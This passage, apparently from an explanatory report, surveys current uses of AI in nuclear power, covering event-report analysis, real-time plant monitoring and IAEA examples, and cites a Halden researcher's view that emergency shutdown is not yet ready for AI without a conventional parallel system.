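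Most current projects concern less critical uses. The NRC is working with French and German organisations on software that analyses written reports of events at nuclear plants. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international exercise on monitoring plants in real time. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (September 2025) lists condition monitoring, fault diagnosis and maintenance planning as classic examples of machine learning in reactor operation.

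In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) writes that the field of emergency shutdown "does not seem ready" for AI-based methods, since the industry has been sceptical even of conventional digital systems there. Bye is a researcher at the Halden project in Norway, not a regulator. He adds that a plant might still use AI safely if a conventional system works in parallel and the safety claim rests on that system instead of the AI.
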